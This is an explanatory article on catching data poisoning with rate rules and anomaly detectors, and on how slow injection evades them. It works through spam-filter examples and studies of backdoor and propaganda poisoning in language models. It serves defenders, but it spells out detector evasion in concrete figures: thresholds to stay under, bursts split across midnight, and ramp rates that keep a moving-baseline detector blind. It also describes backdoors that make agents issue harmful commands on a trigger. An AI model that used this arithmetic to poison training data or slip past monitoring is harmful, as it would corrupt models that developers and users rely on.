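# Detecting data poisoning with rate rules, and how slow injection evades them

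## What is data poisoning, and why watch how fast data arrives?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The attack happens while the model is still learning and the damage stays in the model, unlike the more familiar attack of disguising a bad input to get it past a finished model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the first poisoning attacks to work on computer-worm detection in 2006 and spam filters in 2008.

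An attacker can poison training data by altering existing items or adding new ones. Altering items usually requires a break-in, but adding them often doesn't, because many systems learn from whatever the public sends them, such as emails, reviews, votes, web pages and sensor readings. Poisoning by adding new items, without being able to change existing ones, is called injection, and is the kind an owner might hope to catch by watching the data as it arrives.

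### From an email to a trained filter

Some spam filters learn from their users, who report messages as spam or mark messages in the spam folder as "not spam". When a Gmail user reports an email as spam, Google receives a copy and may analyze it, according to its *Report spam in Gmail*. A single report changes little. Google (2007) explained that it pooled different users' reports about the same message or sender, and began blocking similar emails once many people had marked one as spam.

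The owner may screen a report before it reaches the model. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of abuse at Google, recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, so that a small group cannot supply a large fraction of the training data. Reports that pass go into storage. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) distinguishes two ways of learning from them. Some systems adjust the model a little with every new item. Others collect items in a buffer and retrain from it, either at fixed intervals or when the model's performance drops below a set level. Poisoned items in the buffer do no harm until retraining, so the owner has a second chance to catch them, and *Curie* places its filter between storage and retraining.

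Poisoned data affects a model once the model is retrained on it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who attacked the open-source spam filter SpamBayes in 2008, assumed that an organization retrained the filter regularly, for instance weekly, on everyone's mail. SpamBayes scored words by how often they had appeared in spam and in good mail. If an attacker's messages entered the training set as spam, the filter treated the words in them as more suspect, and the next week's legitimate mail containing those words was more likely to go to the spam folder. Getting the messages into the training set was easy. An owner who retrains on all mail includes the attacker's mail automatically, and an owner who labels mail by hand also includes it, correctly marked as spam.

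The sender of a message controls its content but has no direct control over its label, which users set by voting. Spammers have found ways to control both. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described bots that took over webmail accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam.

The poison count is the number of poisoned items in the training data, and the poison share is the fraction of the data they make up. In one of the SpamBayes experiments, 101 poisoned emails, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, were enough to make the filter useless to most users. The share depends on whether you count messages or words. In one version of the attack, the poisoned emails were 2% of the messages but contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. An owner would therefore have noticed the attack much more easily by counting words than by counting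 messages.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers poison data to get particular bad inputs through a filter, such as one spammer's mail or one piece of malware. The same technique can block legitimate inputs. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the customer's spam folder. Vassilev and colleagues call both of these targeted poisoning, because the model's answers change only on a few chosen cases.

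Other attackers want to degrade the whole model. For example, if a spam filter blocks enough good mail, people switch it off, and then all the spam gets through.

A third aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. Each of the attacker's training examples pairs the same pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, with the answer the attacker wants. The model learns to connect the two. A backdoored spam filter might sort mail correctly for months but still deliver any message that contains a certain odd phrase.

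These aims are not equally easy to detect. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack on overall performance usually shows up in the accuracy measures that owners already track. Targeted poisoning, which they call "notoriously challenging to defend against", can leave those measures unchanged, and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Large neural networks make poisoning even harder to notice because, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, they can memorize poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse at anything else. An owner who waits for the model to misbehave may therefore wait too long, which is a good reason to check data as it arrives.

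### Why owners count

Modern training sets are so large that Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to check them by reading every item. There is also no agreed test for poison, and the guidance for engineers in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* attributes the seriousness of the threat to a lack of standard detections. But an owner can always count incoming items. A rate rule raises an alarm when the number of items arriving in some period, such as an hour or a day, exceeds a limit. It needs only one running total per period, works equally well on Finnish emails and temperature readings, and doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the poison will look like.

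Counting how many items arrive in a given period also catches many attacks. An attacker with a script and a few thousand hijacked accounts can cast all the votes in an afternoon, and has no reason to take longer unless somebody is watching. This produces a burst, which is many related items within a short time. Bursztein reports that spammer groups tried to skew Gmail's filter by marking "massive amounts" of spam as not spam, and counts at least four large attempts in the winter of 2017–18. Bursztein also describes a group of gamblers who bought tickets in bulk to exploit a flaw in the Massachusetts WinFall lottery. The surge of sales at very few shops exposed them.

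Honest users also send data in bursts. In 2007, Google's staff watched charts of the volume of spam reports, and a sudden flood meant that a spammer had found a way past the filter. Those reports were genuine and were the most useful training data the filter would get that week, so discarding them for arriving too fast would have helped the spammer. Lowering the limit of a rate rule gives fewer missed attacks (attacks that finish without triggering an alarm) but more false alarms (alarms when there is no attack). Raising the limit does the opposite.

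Attackers can get around per-account rate limits by spreading the poison across many accounts. Bursztein observes that the industry's widespread use of rate limits has contributed to a black market in accounts and internet addresses, because a buyer with a thousand accounts can keep each one under the limit. Buying accounts costs money and doesn't reduce the total amount of poison, so a rule that covers all accounts together can still detect it. Spreading the poison over time gets around that rule too.

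### Rate times time

If an attacker injects *r* poisoned items a day for *t* days, and the owner keeps them all, the poison count is

*N* = *r* × *t*.

A rate rule puts a ceiling on *r*. It puts none on *t*, and so none on *N*.

Suppose a mail provider receives about 10,000 honest "not spam" reports a day, always between 9,500 and 10,500, and sets an alarm for any day with more than 11,000 reports. An attacker wants to get 20,000 fraudulent reports into the training data.

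| Fraudulent reports a day | Days to reach 20,000 | Total on the busiest day | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 30,500 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 10 | 12,500 | Yes |
| 400 | 50 | 10,900 | No |
| 100 | 200 | 10,600 | No |

The attacker can add up to 500 fraudulent reports a day without triggering an alarm, because even the busiest day of honest reports falls at least 500 short of the limit. At that pace, adding all 20,000 takes 40 days. The rule therefore stretches a one-day attack to 40 days, which gives a person or another check more time to notice it. But the rule itself will never raise an alarm for such an attack, however long it goes on. The delay also doesn't protect a filter trained on 50 days of reports, because the training data contains the same 20,000 fraudulent reports and roughly 500,000 honest ones whether the fraud arrived in one afternoon or at 400 a day.

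However, the time *t* can't be longer than the owner keeps the data. If the filter learns only from the most recent 30 days of data, an attacker adding 400 reports a day can never have more than 12,000 in the training data at once.

The other is that steady poisoning keeps raising the number of poisoned items but not their share of the data. At 400 a day, the share is a little under 4% on both the first day and the fiftieth, because honest reports keep arriving as well. An attacker who needs a fixed number of items can therefore reach it by waiting, but one who needs a certain fraction of the data can't reach it at a steady rate that starts out too low. The fixed number can be small. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) cites a joint study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model. An attacker adding five documents a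 week would reach that number in under a year.

### Steady and rising

There are two ways to inject slowly, and they defeat rules for different reasons.

The attacker in the table who adds 400 reports a day is using low-rate injection, which means adding a small, steady amount over a long time. It works even if the owner's idea of normal is perfectly accurate and never changes. Each day's excess is too small to stand out from ordinary variation, and the rule starts each day's count from zero, so it never adds the excesses together, even after fifty days in a row. The provider's records still contain the evidence, and a rule that carried the excess over from one day to the next could in principle find it.

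Ramped injection starts small and grows, and it depends on a baseline that changes over time. The baseline is the normal level and variation against which a rule compares new data. Few owners can use a fixed limit, because honest traffic grows, shrinks and shifts with the seasons, so most recompute the baseline from recent data. If that data contains poison, the poison becomes part of the baseline.

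Suppose the same provider resets its limit every week to 10% above the previous week's daily average. An attacker adds enough fraudulent reports to raise the average by 4% each week, and the busiest day always stays below the current limit. After ten weeks the provider is receiving about 14,800 reports a day, about 4,800 of them fraudulent, which is twelve times as many as in the steady attack. The poison share has risen from under 4% to nearly a third. Under the old fixed limit of 11,000, this attacker would have risked an alarm on busy days in the second week and set one off every day by the fourth.

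Researchers often call this a boiling-frog attack, after the popular story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in a pot that heats up gradually. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used the name for attacks on a detector that learned from past network traffic what normal traffic looked like. The attacker added slowly increasing amounts of junk traffic over several weeks, so each new version of the detector learned from slightly more distorted data than the last.

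Slow injection can also evade rules that don't count items. *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, by Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, studied a system in which computers estimate the delays between them by giving each machine a position on an imaginary map. The system defended itself with an anomaly rule, which rejects items too far from normal. In this case, the rule rejected any reported position that differed too much from earlier ones. A malicious machine at position (120, 100) would report (120.5, 100.5), which was close enough to pass. Its neighbors adjusted their own positions to match, and the next false report moved slightly further from there. The system wasn't training a model, but it had the same weakness, because the reports that the rule accepted changed what it treated as normal.

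Low-rate and ramped injection call for different remedies. A longer memory helps against low-rate injection because it gives small excesses time to add up. It helps much less against ramped injection if the baseline keeps rising too. To detect ramped injection, the owner needs a standard of normal that the attacker cannot shift, such as a fixed reference period or data from contributors the owner has reason to trust. However, honest traffic also drifts away from a fixed reference, so false alarms increase as the reference ages.

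## How does a rule decide that incoming data is suspicious?

A rule computes a number from the new data and raises an alarm if the number passes a limit. What it catches depends mostly on what the owner chooses to count and what they treat as normal.

Suppose again that a mail provider learns from users' "not spam" reports. It receives 10,000 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 100, which means that the count falls between 9,900 and 10,100 on about two days in three. Of these, about 25 a day, with a standard deviation of 5, concern messages that mention one small bank. They form a slice, a part of the stream that the owner counts separately. An attacker wants fake messages from the bank to reach people's inboxes and plans to add 250 fraudulent reports to that slice.

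If items arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of the average, which gives 100 for an average of 10,000 and 5 for an average of 25. Real traffic usually varies more than this because honest items also come in bursts, so an owner should measure the variation instead of calculating it from the average.

### Counting within a window

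The simplest rate rule is a fixed cap. The owner divides time into windows, such as calendar days, counts the items *C* in each window, and raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a limit *L*. The rule stores only *C* for the current window and *L*. TensorFlow Data Validation, a library that checks data before a model trains on it, has a rule of this kind. According to its reference guide, it reports an anomaly when a dataset contains more examples than a maximum chosen by the owner.

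A fixed cap misses anything that stays within it. It can also miss a burst that spans two windows, because the count restarts with each window. If the cap on the bank slice is 40 reports a day and 25 other reports arrive each day, an attacker can add 15 fraudulent reports just before midnight and 15 just after. Each day's total is 40, so the rule raises no alarm, although 30 fraudulent reports have arrived within minutes.

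A sliding window closes this gap. The rule counts the items that arrived in the last *W* hours and compares that count with *L*. Shortly after midnight, a 24-hour sliding window would contain about 25 honest reports and all 30 fraudulent ones, well over the cap. This takes more storage, because the rule needs the arrival time of every item in the window to know when to drop it. Hourly subtotals take less storage but give only an approximate count. Items that have left the window no longer count, so if an attacker waits *W* hours between batches, the rule never counts one batch together with the next.

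### Setting the limit in standard deviations

Factories have long used control charts to decide when a measurement is far enough from normal to stop the line and look for a fault. The standard type, the Shewhart chart, sets its upper limit at

*L* = *μ* + *kσ*,

where *μ* is the baseline average, *σ* is the standard deviation and *k* is a number the owner chooses. The rule stores *μ* and *σ* as well as the current count. The default in JMP's *How are control limits calculated for the different Shewhart control charts?*, a guide to a statistics package, is *k* = 3. If the data follow a bell curve, that gives about 27 false alarms in 10,000 samples, according to teaching notes from Auburn University. This figure includes counts that are unusually low. A rule that looks only for unusually high counts would give half as many, or one false alarm in about two years of daily checks.

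With *k* = 3, the provider's limit is 10,300 reports for the whole stream and 40 for the bank slice. If the attacker sends all 250 fraudulent reports on an otherwise average day, the two counts look very different:

| What the provider counts | Normal day | Limit | Day of the attack | Deviations above normal | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream | 10,000 | 10,300 | 10,250 | 2.5 | No |
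| Bank slice | 25 | 40 | 275 | 50 | Yes |

The rule for the whole stream catches the attack if the honest count is more than 50 above average that day, which happens on about three days in ten. The rule for the slice is practically certain to catch it.

### Choosing the slice

Slicing a stream makes poison easier to detect when all of it falls into one slice. If an owner divides a stream into *m* equal slices, the average count in each is *m* times smaller and the standard deviation is √*m* times smaller. The same amount of poison is therefore √*m* times as many standard deviations in its slice as in the whole stream. The bank slice is one four-hundredth of the provider's stream, so poison that measures 2.5 standard deviations in the whole stream measures √400 × 2.5 = 50 in the slice, as the table shows.

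This gain depends entirely on the poison landing in one slice. If the attacker spread 250 reports evenly over 400 slices, each slice would get less than one extra report, or about an eighth of a deviation. The whole stream would still be 2.5 deviations above normal, so the coarse count would be the better detector.

An owner therefore has to guess what an attacker will be forced to concentrate. Someone who wants to get fake bank messages through a filter needs reports about messages that look like the bank's, so slicing by topic exposes those reports even if they come from a thousand accounts. Slicing by account would miss them, though it would catch a single account that votes on everything. Backdoors are harder to detect because, although the poisoned items all share a trigger and a slice of items containing it would show the attack clearly, the owner doesn't know the trigger and so can't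 set up that slice in advance.

A monitor can slice the stream in several ways at once and also count the whole stream, but each extra slice is another source of false alarms. The deviation rule also fails on very small slices. If a slice averages one item every twenty days, a single legitimate item is more than four standard deviations above normal.

### Adding up evidence over several days

If the attacker sends five fraudulent reports a day to the bank slice instead of 250 at once, the average daily count rises from 25 to 30, which is one deviation above normal and two below the limit. Normal variation in the honest reports pushes the count past the limit of 40 on about one day in 44, so the attacker will have sent an average of about 220 reports by the first alarm.

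A longer window does better. Over *n* days, a steady excess of *r* items a day adds up to *rn*. The standard deviation of the total grows only to *σ*√*n*, because high days and low days partly cancel out. Measured in standard deviations, the excess is

*z* = *rn* / (*σ*√*n*) = (*r*/*σ*) × √*n*.

In the bank slice, *z* reaches 3 after nine days at five reports a day, and after 225 days at one a day. If the provider counts only the whole stream, where *σ* is 100, even five a day would take 3,600 days, or nearly ten years.

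Long windows catch bursts poorly, though. Sixty extra reports in one day raise the bank slice's daily count by 12 deviations, but its 225-day total by less than one.

An exponentially weighted moving average is a way to use many days of evidence while storing a single number. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026) gives the formula as

*E*ₜ = *λX*ₜ + (1 − *λ*)*E*ₜ₋₁,

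where *X*ₜ is today's count, *E*ₜ₋₁ is yesterday's weighted average and *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1. The starting value is the normal average. With *λ* = 0.1, today's count makes up 10% of the average, yesterday's 9% and the day before's 8.1%, and the last seven days together make up about half. Once the rule has run for a few weeks, it raises an alarm when

*E*ₜ > *μ* + *kσ*√(*λ*/(2 − *λ*)).

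The square root lowers the limit because an average varies less than a single day's count. Rogue Wave's *EWMA*, from a charting library's documentation, uses *λ* = 0.1 and *k* = 2.7 in an example. Those values give the bank slice a limit of about 28.1. Five fraudulent reports a day would typically push the weighted average past that limit on the tenth day, after 50 reports instead of 220.

However, this rule detects large changes more slowly than a Shewhart chart, as Rogue Wave also notes. A new day's excess enters the average at only a tenth of its size, so a one-day burst has to exceed about 31 reports to cause an alarm that day, compared with 16 under the plain three-deviation rule. It makes sense to run both rules. Even then, an attacker who adds one report a day raises the weighted average to just 26, a level that variation in honest reports often reaches by itself. The other common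 rule with a long memory is CUSUM, which adds up small excesses until their total passes a limit.

Some charts also test for patterns. SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts* gives seven steadily increasing points in a row as an example of a trend. This test catches ramped injection only if the ramp is steep compared with ordinary variation. The honest count in the bank slice typically moves by several reports from day to day, so if the attacker adds one more report each day, the run will almost always break before the seventh day.

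### Measuring distance instead of counting

An anomaly rule can look at what an item contains. The owner first turns each item into a list of numbers, or features, such as its length or how often certain words appear in it. One simple measure of how unusual an item is combines its deviations on all the features:

*d* = √( Σ ((*x*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)/*σ*ⱼ)² ).

Here *x*ⱼ is the item's value on feature *j*, and *μ*ⱼ and *σ*ⱼ are the normal average and standard deviation of that feature. The rule stores *μ*ⱼ and *σ*ⱼ for every feature and flags the item if *d* exceeds a threshold. Other versions store a sample of genuine items and measure how far the new item is from its nearest neighbors in that sample.

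Such rules can be effective against attackers who don't try to hide. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested an outlier filter against "optimal" attacks, which calculate the most damaging training examples possible. The examples had to take valid values but didn't have to look normal, and the filter prevented most of the damage. Label flipping, in which the attacker gives items the wrong labels, did less damage to an unprotected model. But flipped items were much harder to detect, so label flipping did more harm than the optimal attacks when the filter was in place. The fraudulent "not spam" report is this harder type, since the message can be ordinary spam and only the vote is false.

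A distance rule's general weakness is its assumption that poisoned data looks different from clean data. Vassilev and colleagues make the same point about cleaning training data in general in their taxonomy (NIST, 2025). They add that the cleaning methods work better against backdoors when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data than when the attack is stealthy.

Using many features can also hide an anomaly in one of them. Suppose an item has 100 independent features that each follow a bell curve. For honest items, *d*² averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. An item that is five standard deviations from normal on one feature and ordinary on the rest has a *d*² of about 124, which is only 1.7 standard deviations above average. The same dilution hid the bank slice in the whole stream, and a similar remedy is to check important features separately.

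A distance rule checks items one at a time, so it would pass 250 plausible reports as readily as one. An owner can address this by comparing whole batches. TensorFlow's library can compute each category's share of the data in two batches and report an anomaly if the largest change in any share exceeds a threshold. If the provider uses topics as categories, the one-day attack raises the bank's share from 0.25% to about 2.7%, and any threshold below 2.4 percentage points catches it. Injecting five reports a day instead raises the share by 0.05 points on the first day. The share then stays constant, so comparing each later batch with the previous one shows no change.

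### Frozen and moving baselines

That last problem comes from the baseline. The owner measures a frozen baseline once, over a period with no known attack, and then keeps it. A moving baseline updates from recent data.

The batch comparison uses a moving baseline with the shortest possible memory, since it defines normal by the previous day's data alone. TensorFlow's library can do the same for counts, reporting an anomaly when the number of examples in a batch divided by the number in the previous batch exceeds a limit. A ramp can evade this limit just as it evaded the one the provider reset every week.

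A baseline with a longer memory slows the attacker down but can still be evaded. Suppose the provider compares each day's count with the weighted average, using *λ* = 0.1. If the attacker sends a steady five fraudulent reports a day, the baseline absorbs them within a few weeks and the rule no longer measures any excess. The attacker can inject more by increasing the dose gradually. If the daily dose rises by *g* reports each day, the baseline rises too, but lags behind. Each day the increase widens the gap by *g* and the update closes a fraction *λ* of it, so the gap settles at *g*/*λ*. An attacker who adds one more report every five days (*g* = 0.2) is therefore only two reports above the baseline on average, or 0.4 deviations. After 250 days the bank slice would be getting 50 fraudulent reports a day, twice the number of honest ones, and the measured excess would still be two. Against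 a frozen baseline, the same day would be ten deviations above normal.

*Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a catalog of attack techniques from the US research nonprofit MITRE, also describes attacks on the detector's own training data. NIST gives the example of systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift over time, which gives an attacker a chance to teach the detector that corrupted sensor readings are normal.

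Freezing the baseline avoids this, but the rule becomes outdated as the normal number of reports changes. If honest reports about the bank grew by 5% a month, an average day would exceed the limit of 40 after ten months, and the provider would get false alarms most days.

One compromise is to let the baseline move but keep it well behind the present. If the provider compares today's count with the weighted average from 90 days earlier, the gap in the ramp example grows from 2 reports to 20, or four deviations, which is enough for an alarm. To bring the gap back to 2, the attacker would have to increase the dose at a tenth of the rate. Legitimate growth of 5% a month adds only about four reports over the same 90 days, so it doesn't raise an alarm by itself, although it does bring the count closer to the alarm threshold.

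### What official and industry guidance recommends

Published guidance mostly tells owners of training data to watch for changes in its distribution. Microsoft advises them to learn what is statistically normal for their data, measure its variation daily and send alerts when it changes. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends checking for outliers and wrong labels before training, and monitoring continuously for shifts. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a growing catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, recommends cleaning the data before training, and again at intervals if the model keeps learning. It also lists drift in the training data as a possible sign of poisoning. *Development-time threats*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, advises developers of AI agents to look for statistical anomalies in the training data.

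Microsoft's recommendation is sensible, but the owner must still choose the window, threshold, slices and baseline. Some vagueness is unavoidable because no single setting would suit every stream. However, an owner who followed the recommendation by comparing each day's data with the day before would miss both kinds of slow injection.

The most detailed government advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* recommends anomaly detection to remove suspicious items before training, and cleaning the data before every training or fine-tuning run. To help tell poisoning from data drift, the natural change in data over time, the NSA advises that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely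 to be an attack.

This is probably right about how often each occurs, because legitimate data drifts all the time and few streams are under slow attack. But it is a risky way to sort alarms. An owner who decides that a slow change is drift will turn to remedies for drift, such as retraining regularly on the latest data, which the NSA recommends. If the change was actually slow poisoning, the latest data contains most of the poison.

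MITRE's more specific advice about rates addresses a different problem, people sending too many queries to a finished model. It recommends combining short-term limits on bursts with longer-term quotas for each user, device or other identity, and watching for people who evade the limits by spreading their requests over many accounts. An owner could apply the same combination to training data, with the quota limiting how much any one contributor can add over time.

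## How much poison does an attacker need?

Waiting helps an attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned items but not one who needs a fixed share of the data, so slow injection is practical only for some attacks. The difference grows with the size of the stream. An attacker who needs a fixed number can add the same few items a day however much honest data arrives. If *h* honest items arrive each day, an attacker who needs a share *s* of the data needs a daily rate of

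*r* = *hs*/(1 − *s*).

With 10,000 honest items a day, a share of 1% takes 101 poisoned items a day. With a million, it takes 10,101.

The size of the stream also affects how easily poison can be detected from the total count. If honest items arrive independently, the standard deviation of their daily count is √*h*, so a 1% share of poison raises the total by about one standard deviation in the smaller stream and ten in the larger. A constant 101 poisoned items a day raises it by about one standard deviation in the smaller stream but only a tenth of one in the larger. Larger systems can therefore more easily detect attacks that need a fixed share of the data, but have more trouble detecting those that need only a fixed number of items.

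### Common words and rare words

In the SpamBayes attack of 2008, 101 emails ruined a spam filter trained on 10,000, a share usually quoted as 1%. In one version, each attack email contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words. A list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups did more damage because it included slang and misspellings common in real mail.

Whether the 101 or the 1% mattered depends on how SpamBayes scores a word. Apart from a correction for words it has rarely seen, the score is

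*f*ₛ / (*f*ₛ + *f*₉),

where *f*ₛ is the fraction of spam emails that contain the word and *f*₉ is the fraction of good emails that do. A score near 1 points to spam.

Suppose half the training set is spam, and a common word appears in 1% of good emails and 0.1% of spam. Also suppose a rare word, such as the name of a rival's new product, appears in two good emails and no spam, however large the training set is.

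| Word | Honest emails | Attack emails | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10,000 | 101 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Common | 100,000 | 101 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Rare | 10,000 | 20 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Rare | 100,000 | 20 | 0 | 0.91 |

For the common word, the number of attack emails needed grows in proportion to the training set. In the larger set, it would take about 1,010 to get the score back up to 0.68. But for the rare word, twenty attack emails do the same damage in either training set, because they only have to outweigh the same two honest emails.

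Most words in an email are common, though, and blocking one chosen target message took far more than 20 attack emails. When Nelson and colleagues added 100 attack emails, each containing about half of the target's words, to a training set of 5,000, the filter misclassified the target only 32% of the time.

### 250 documents

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker poisoning a language model controlled a share of its training text, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount to plant for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly.

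The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest model got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random, that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

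The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text, and the successful attacks ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution because they can learn from fewer examples. The rare-word arithmetic suggests another reason. If no honest document contains the trigger, the model can learn what follows it only from the poisoned documents, however much clean text is added. This second explanation fits better with the runs that changed only the amount of clean text and not the model's size, since the attack worked about equally well in those too.

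The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the trigger made the model answer in German. Across the same hundredfold range of dataset sizes, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate.

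### Backdoors that have to last

All these results are for backdoors with an unusual trigger and a simple response, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They don't show that 250 documents can plant a backdoor that survives a developer's later training. When Souly and colleagues trained a model whose backdoor made it switch to German to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. That test made the defender's job easier than usual, because a defender would not normally know which behavior to train away.

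*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues found a gibberish backdoor persisted through later training when the poison made up 0.001% of the original training data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder attack. They planted a backdoor meant to make an AI agent issue a harmful command when it met a trigger, and to survive three later stages of clean training. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and the poison was 0.1% of its 100 billion training tokens. Given 32 tries at each prompt, the agent issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that ordinary requests can contain, but on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

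Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, in a single run with the rare string. The success rate fell to 1.4%, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at 0.1%. The backdoor barely worked, even with ten times the 250 documents used in the gibberish study, so 250 is not a general figure for language models. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the text, because all the models read the same amount of text.

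### Changing what a model says without a trigger

Some attackers want to influence every answer on a subject without using a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short texts that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model preferred the favored company in new comparisons. Clean models preferred it a little over half the time.

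The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size. The token counts follow from the training sets, which contained about 40 tokens per parameter.

| Model size (parameters) | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Increase before fine-tuning | Increase after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
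| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

The two middle rows have nearly the same number of poisoned examples, and the effect before fine-tuning is similar even though their share of the data differs by a factor of ten. This suggests that the effect depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. The evidence is weak, though, because the larger model may have learned more from each example. Clean fine-tuning also removed most of the effect in the larger model.

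Poisoning a model with medical misinformation doesn't require a trigger either. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main finding of a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The misinformation came from 2,000 generated articles. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so an owner who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

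These figures cover only one amount of poison in one amount of text, so they don't show whether 2,000 articles would have the same effect in a corpus ten times as large. Honest writing about vaccines is plentiful, so by the rare-word argument a larger corpus should dilute the misinformation. This attack would then depend more on the poisoned share of the corpus than a backdoor does.

### Making the whole model worse

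The clearest case for share is an attack on a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned language models with clean ones trained in the same way, and measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text. For a poison share *ε*, the increase was roughly

Δ ≈ *Cε*ᵃ.

The exponent *a* determines how much dilution reduces the damage. Halving the share of poison halves the damage if *a* = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if *a* = 2.

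A standard argument gives *a* = 2. A poison share of *ε* shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to *ε*. If training has reached a minimum of the error, the error curve is flat there, so a small shift raises the error only in proportion to *ε*². The argument assumes that the training objective changes smoothly with the poison share and that the clean model is at a minimum. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time, so the argument must fail somewhere for real models.

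Halder and colleagues propose that the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. They worked out the consequences exactly for a simplified linear model, in which an honest example is larger than *t* with probability *t*⁻ᑫ, so a smaller *q* means more extremes. A cap *τ* limits the influence of any one example. Raising the cap preserves more information from honest examples but gives each poisoned example more influence.

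The result depends on how much data there is for each parameter. If the ratio of data to parameters stays fixed as the poison share shrinks, the extra error is

*K*₁*τ*⁻ᑫ + *K*₂*ετ*².

The first term is the honest information lost to the cap, and the second is the damage from poison. The best cap balances the two, so *τ* scales as *ε* to the power −1/(*q* + 2), and the remaining error is proportional to *ε* to the power *q*/(*q* + 2).

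If every parameter has ample data, the poison is averaged with many honest examples before it affects the result. The extra error is proportional to

(*K*₃*τ*¹⁻ᑫ + *K*₄*ετ*)²,

and with the best cap it falls as *ε* to the power 2 − 2/*q*.

For *q* = 2, these exponents are 1/2 and 1. Cutting the poison share to a hundredth therefore cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second, whereas the smooth theory predicts a ten-thousandth. Dilution helps less in the first case because a parameter may have so few honest examples that a single poisoned one outweighs them. Rare words are easy to poison for much the same reason.

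In both cases, a fixed number of poisoned items does less and less damage as honest data accumulates, so an attacker with this aim has to keep injecting in proportion to the stream. Applying the theory to language models requires further assumptions, mainly that limited training time acts like the cap, and Halder and colleagues leave these to future work. Their experiments also used larger poison shares than the backdoor studies, so the power law may not hold for shares of a few parts per million.

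### Does spreading the poison out weaken it?

Developers usually shuffle the data before training a model from scratch. Documents that an attacker published over two years then end up at random positions, just as they would if the attacker had published them all on one day, so slow injection doesn't make the poison less potent.

In the main runs by Souly and colleagues, poisoned documents were on average about a billion tokens apart in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data and about 48 million apart in the smallest model's. The backdoor worked equally well in both models, so the larger one had not lost the effect of one poisoned document by the time it trained on the next.

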